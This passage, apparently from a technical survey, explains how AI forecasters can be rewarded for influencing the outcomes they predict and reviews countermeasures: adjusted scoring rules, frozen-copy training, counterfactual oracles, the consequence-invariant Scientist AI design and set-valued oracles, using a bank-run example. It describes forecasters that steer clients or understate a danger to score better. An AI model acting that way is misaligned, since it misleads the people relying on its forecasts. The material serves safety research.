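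With three or more outcomes, preventing the forecaster from gaining when it makes the client worse off conflicts with rewarding detailed forecasts. Suppose the client values a good result at 1, a middling one at 0.5 and a bad one at 0. A certain middling result is then worth the same to the client as an even chance of good or bad. If the forecaster earned more from the certain result, it would also gain by replacing the gamble with a 99% chance of middling and a 1% chance of bad, which is slightly worse for the client. A similar problem arises if the gamble pays more. The payment must therefore be the same for both, so it can't strictly reward the forecaster for telling them apart.

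Boeken and colleagues get around this limit by assuming the client knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some amount Δ. The client can then pay the value of the outcome plus Δ times a proper score that runs from 0 to 1. This gives the forecaster a strict incentive to be accurate about the chosen action, but the score is too small to make the forecaster prefer a worse action. Suppose two actions have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and Δ is 0.2. Using the Brier score with 1 added, the forecaster expects 0.65 if the client takes the better action and at most about 0.41 if it takes the worse one. If the client has overestimated the gap, the forecaster may steer it towards a more predictable action, but under the Brier score the client loses at most a quarter of Δ in expected value.

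In some decisions, the client can also judge a recommendation that it didn't follow. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way to score a recommended action against an outside outcome, whether or not the client took that action. A farmer who ignores advice to cover a crop still learns whether there was a frost, and can work out what the advice was worth. The adviser therefore has no stake in the farmer's choice. This works because covering the crop doesn't change the weather. It wouldn't work for a manager choosing between two developers, because the outcome depends on which one the manager chooses.

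A forecaster may also care about a decision for reasons unrelated to its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules to get such forecasters to report their true beliefs.

These payments let the client choose which outcomes the forecaster favours, and are not meant to make the forecaster indifferent. The client must therefore be able to measure what it values. With several experts, the client must also avoid rewarding any of them for the project's failure, so Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that experts should not be able to short-sell shares in the project. An ordinary market scoring rule gives a short position to a trader who lowers the price.

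### Training without credit for influence

A developer can keep the scoring rule and change how the forecaster learns from it. Ordinary supervised training, for example, does not reward influence, because it holds the outcome distribution fixed while adjusting the forecast. In the simplest version, the forecaster announces p, the trainer observes the resulting chance f(p), and the forecaster switches to the report that would have scored best at that chance. Under a strictly proper rule, that report is f(p), so the forecast can stop changing only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

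In the bank-run example, a forecaster that starts at 0.300 moves to 0.246, 0.195, 0.155 and 0.127, and settles at 0.1. One that starts at 0.700 moves to 0.718 and 0.738 and settles at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained this way could be safer because its forecasts are honest and it does not choose between fixed points to serve any goal. But the fixed point it reaches still has consequences, because a forecaster that starts at 0.59 ends up calming depositors and one that starts at 0.61 ends up alarming them.

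They obtain a similar result for a forecaster that learns over many rounds. The forecaster's regret is how much better it could have scored on the distributions that actually arose. In their setting, its average regret shrinks to zero if and only if its average prediction error does.

As Hudson's experiments suggested, competition with a frozen copy (an identical copy whose report the trainer treats as a constant) gives the same training update. The two reports match, so the copy's stake in the outcome cancels the forecaster's own and only the reward for accuracy remains. The table uses the Brier score and shows the slopes of the expected score for the event with a base chance of 0.3 and an influence of 0.2. A negative slope pushes the report down.

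| Training signal | Slope at a report of 0.4 | Slope at a report of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score, including influence | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Outcome distribution held fixed | −0.16 | 0 |
| Score minus a frozen copy's score | −0.16 | 0 |

The two methods suit different kinds of training, however. Holding the distribution fixed requires the trainer to calculate the update from the scoring formula, which reinforcement learning does not do. A frozen copy can cancel the reward for influence in reinforcement learning too, and the trainer does not need to know anything about f.

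This cancellation applies to small changes in the report. If the forecaster's influence exceeds one half, a report far from the copy's can still outscore it, so a trainer that tries widely scattered reports might reinforce a dishonest one. The trainer must also keep replacing the copy with the updated model, because an old copy would act as a fixed baseline.

Conditional forecasts avoid the problem of choosing between fixed points. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, each action has only one accurate forecast. Boeken and colleagues show that one round of retraining then produces the accurate forecast, and further rounds leave it unchanged. Their result assumes that every action has some chance of being taken, and that the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

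### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a more direct way to cut the link between forecast and outcome, called a counterfactual oracle. For each question, a random device decides whether anyone will read the oracle's answer. If nobody will, an automatic process scores the answer against what happens. If people do read it, the oracle receives no reward.

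Let e be the chance that an answer goes unread, and q₀ the event's chance in that case. If the oracle reports p, its expected reward is e × S(p, q₀), which is highest when p = q₀. The oracle can't raise its score by influencing people with a different answer, because it is scored only when nobody reads the answer.

The method needs a reliable way to keep some answers secret, and nobody can use those answers. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, the developer gets one training score for every hundred questions. The published answers must also have no effect on the outcomes that the unread answers predict, or the system could use a published answer to make an unread one come true.

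The method removes only the incentive to influence the event through the answer. The reward still contains G(q₀), so an oracle that can send messages or spend money gains by making the event more predictable in the unread case, as it would under ordinary scoring.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this premise is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast. The oracle reports 20%, depositors read it, and under the earlier formula the chance falls to about 16%.

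How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. In the example where policy makers impose distancing after a high forecast, a counterfactual oracle would forecast a large wave of Covid-19 with certainty. Distancing would then prevent the wave, so the forecast would be wrong about what happened, but the policy makers would have had the information they needed. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money, however, needs to know the chance of a run after everyone has read the paper.

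### Training on a fixed record

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design intended to prevent a forecaster from developing any interest in outcomes. The design trains a Predictor on a fixed dataset to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given that data. The data distinguish facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, while a newspaper article counts only as evidence that somebody wrote it. This distinction is meant to make the Predictor less likely to imitate the people described in the data.

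The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in the training process may reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, once people use them. This applies to the training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model. The developer may record what happened after a forecast and include it in the data for a later model, but may not use it to grade the current one.

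Training on questions that have already resolved can meet this requirement, because the model's answers can't affect past events. Training on open questions violates it if the model's answers or actions can influence the events being forecast. Releasing whichever version had the best record in live use also violates it if that version's record was good partly because its forecasts influenced events.

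The Predictor can still reason about its own influence. A user can ask how likely a bank run would be if the system announced 10%, and the Predictor treats the announcement as one more cause. A separate program, the scaffold, selects what to release. It searches for a fixed point, which is an announcement that still matches the Predictor's forecast once the announcement's effects are included. If there are several, it selects one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there is none, it can select the announcement that comes closest.

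An obvious objection is that a capable system trained to reduce its errors might learn to change the world to fit its predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting consequences doesn't require pursuing them, and that nothing in the training signal favours a Predictor that pursues them. They accept that a dangerous Predictor could still arise by accident, and prove a bound on the probability:

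chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping possible Predictors according to how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, each understating a danger, and that C is modest because training has no signal that points towards such errors. They don't measure either number, but if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

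The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data to produce a harmful forecaster. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model might hold knowledge it can't express in words, which would make hidden aims harder to detect.

The design is some way from current practice. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but do not provide a finished method for it. Developers build today's AI forecasters from pretrained language models, and Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor should not start from one. They suggest, though, that experiments with such models could provide evidence about the approach.

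### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig considers it normal for forecasts to influence people, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. The danger, in Heitzig's view, is letting the system choose between several self-fulfilling answers. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure accurate, so by picking one, the system also decides the startup's chance of success.

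Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance. The rule must do more than require that the set contain the probability after the announcement. A set containing only 10% and a set containing only 90% both meet that requirement, so the oracle would again have a choice. The range from 0 to 100% always meets it but gives the founder no information.

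The proposed rule is stricter. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers narrowed it down in any way and acted on the narrower answer. The oracle reports the smallest set that satisfies this rule. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a set exists.

The oracle builds this set starting with the chance of success if it gives no answer, which is 40% in Heitzig's example. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to 31%, so it adds 31%, and then adds the chances that would follow from announcing 31% or both numbers together. The finished set is a continuous range from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points above it up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a process that starts at 40% never reaches them. Heitzig also describes a version that must include every self-fulfilling answer. In this example, that version's set runs from 10% to 90%, which is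 even-handed but too wide to help the founder much.

The answer is often simple when the oracle may report only unbroken ranges. If higher announcements never lower the event's chance, and readers never react to a range more extremely than to the numbers within it, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to a fixed point. A reader would reach that fixed point by asking repeatedly, each time taking the last answer into account.

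Heitzig suggests that this rule could let Bengio and colleagues' scaffold handle multiple fixed points without discretion. The scaffold would still rely on a Predictor that honestly estimates how people would react to each possible announcement. The oracle makes only one announcement, so only one of those estimates is ever tested. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the rest, and whether the smallest set or the even-handed one is better.

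The table applies these methods to the bank-run example, assuming a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. It leaves out divergence scoring, which would need a second, independent chance of the same run.

| Method | Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Brier score | 100% | 95% |
| Brier score plus 1 if the bank survives | 2% | 8% |
| Distribution held fixed, starting below 60% | 10% | 10% |
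| Distribution held fixed, starting above 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 16% |
| Scaffold that prefers the lower risk of a run | 10% | 10% |
| Heitzig's smallest range | 10% to 20% | 10% to 16% |

The bonus gives the lowest chance of a run, but the announced forecast is six points too low because the bonus rewards the forecaster for calming depositors by understating the danger. A client who cares only about the bank might accept that error, but a depositor would get a more reliable number from the scaffold, provided that whoever wrote its rules also wanted the bank to survive.
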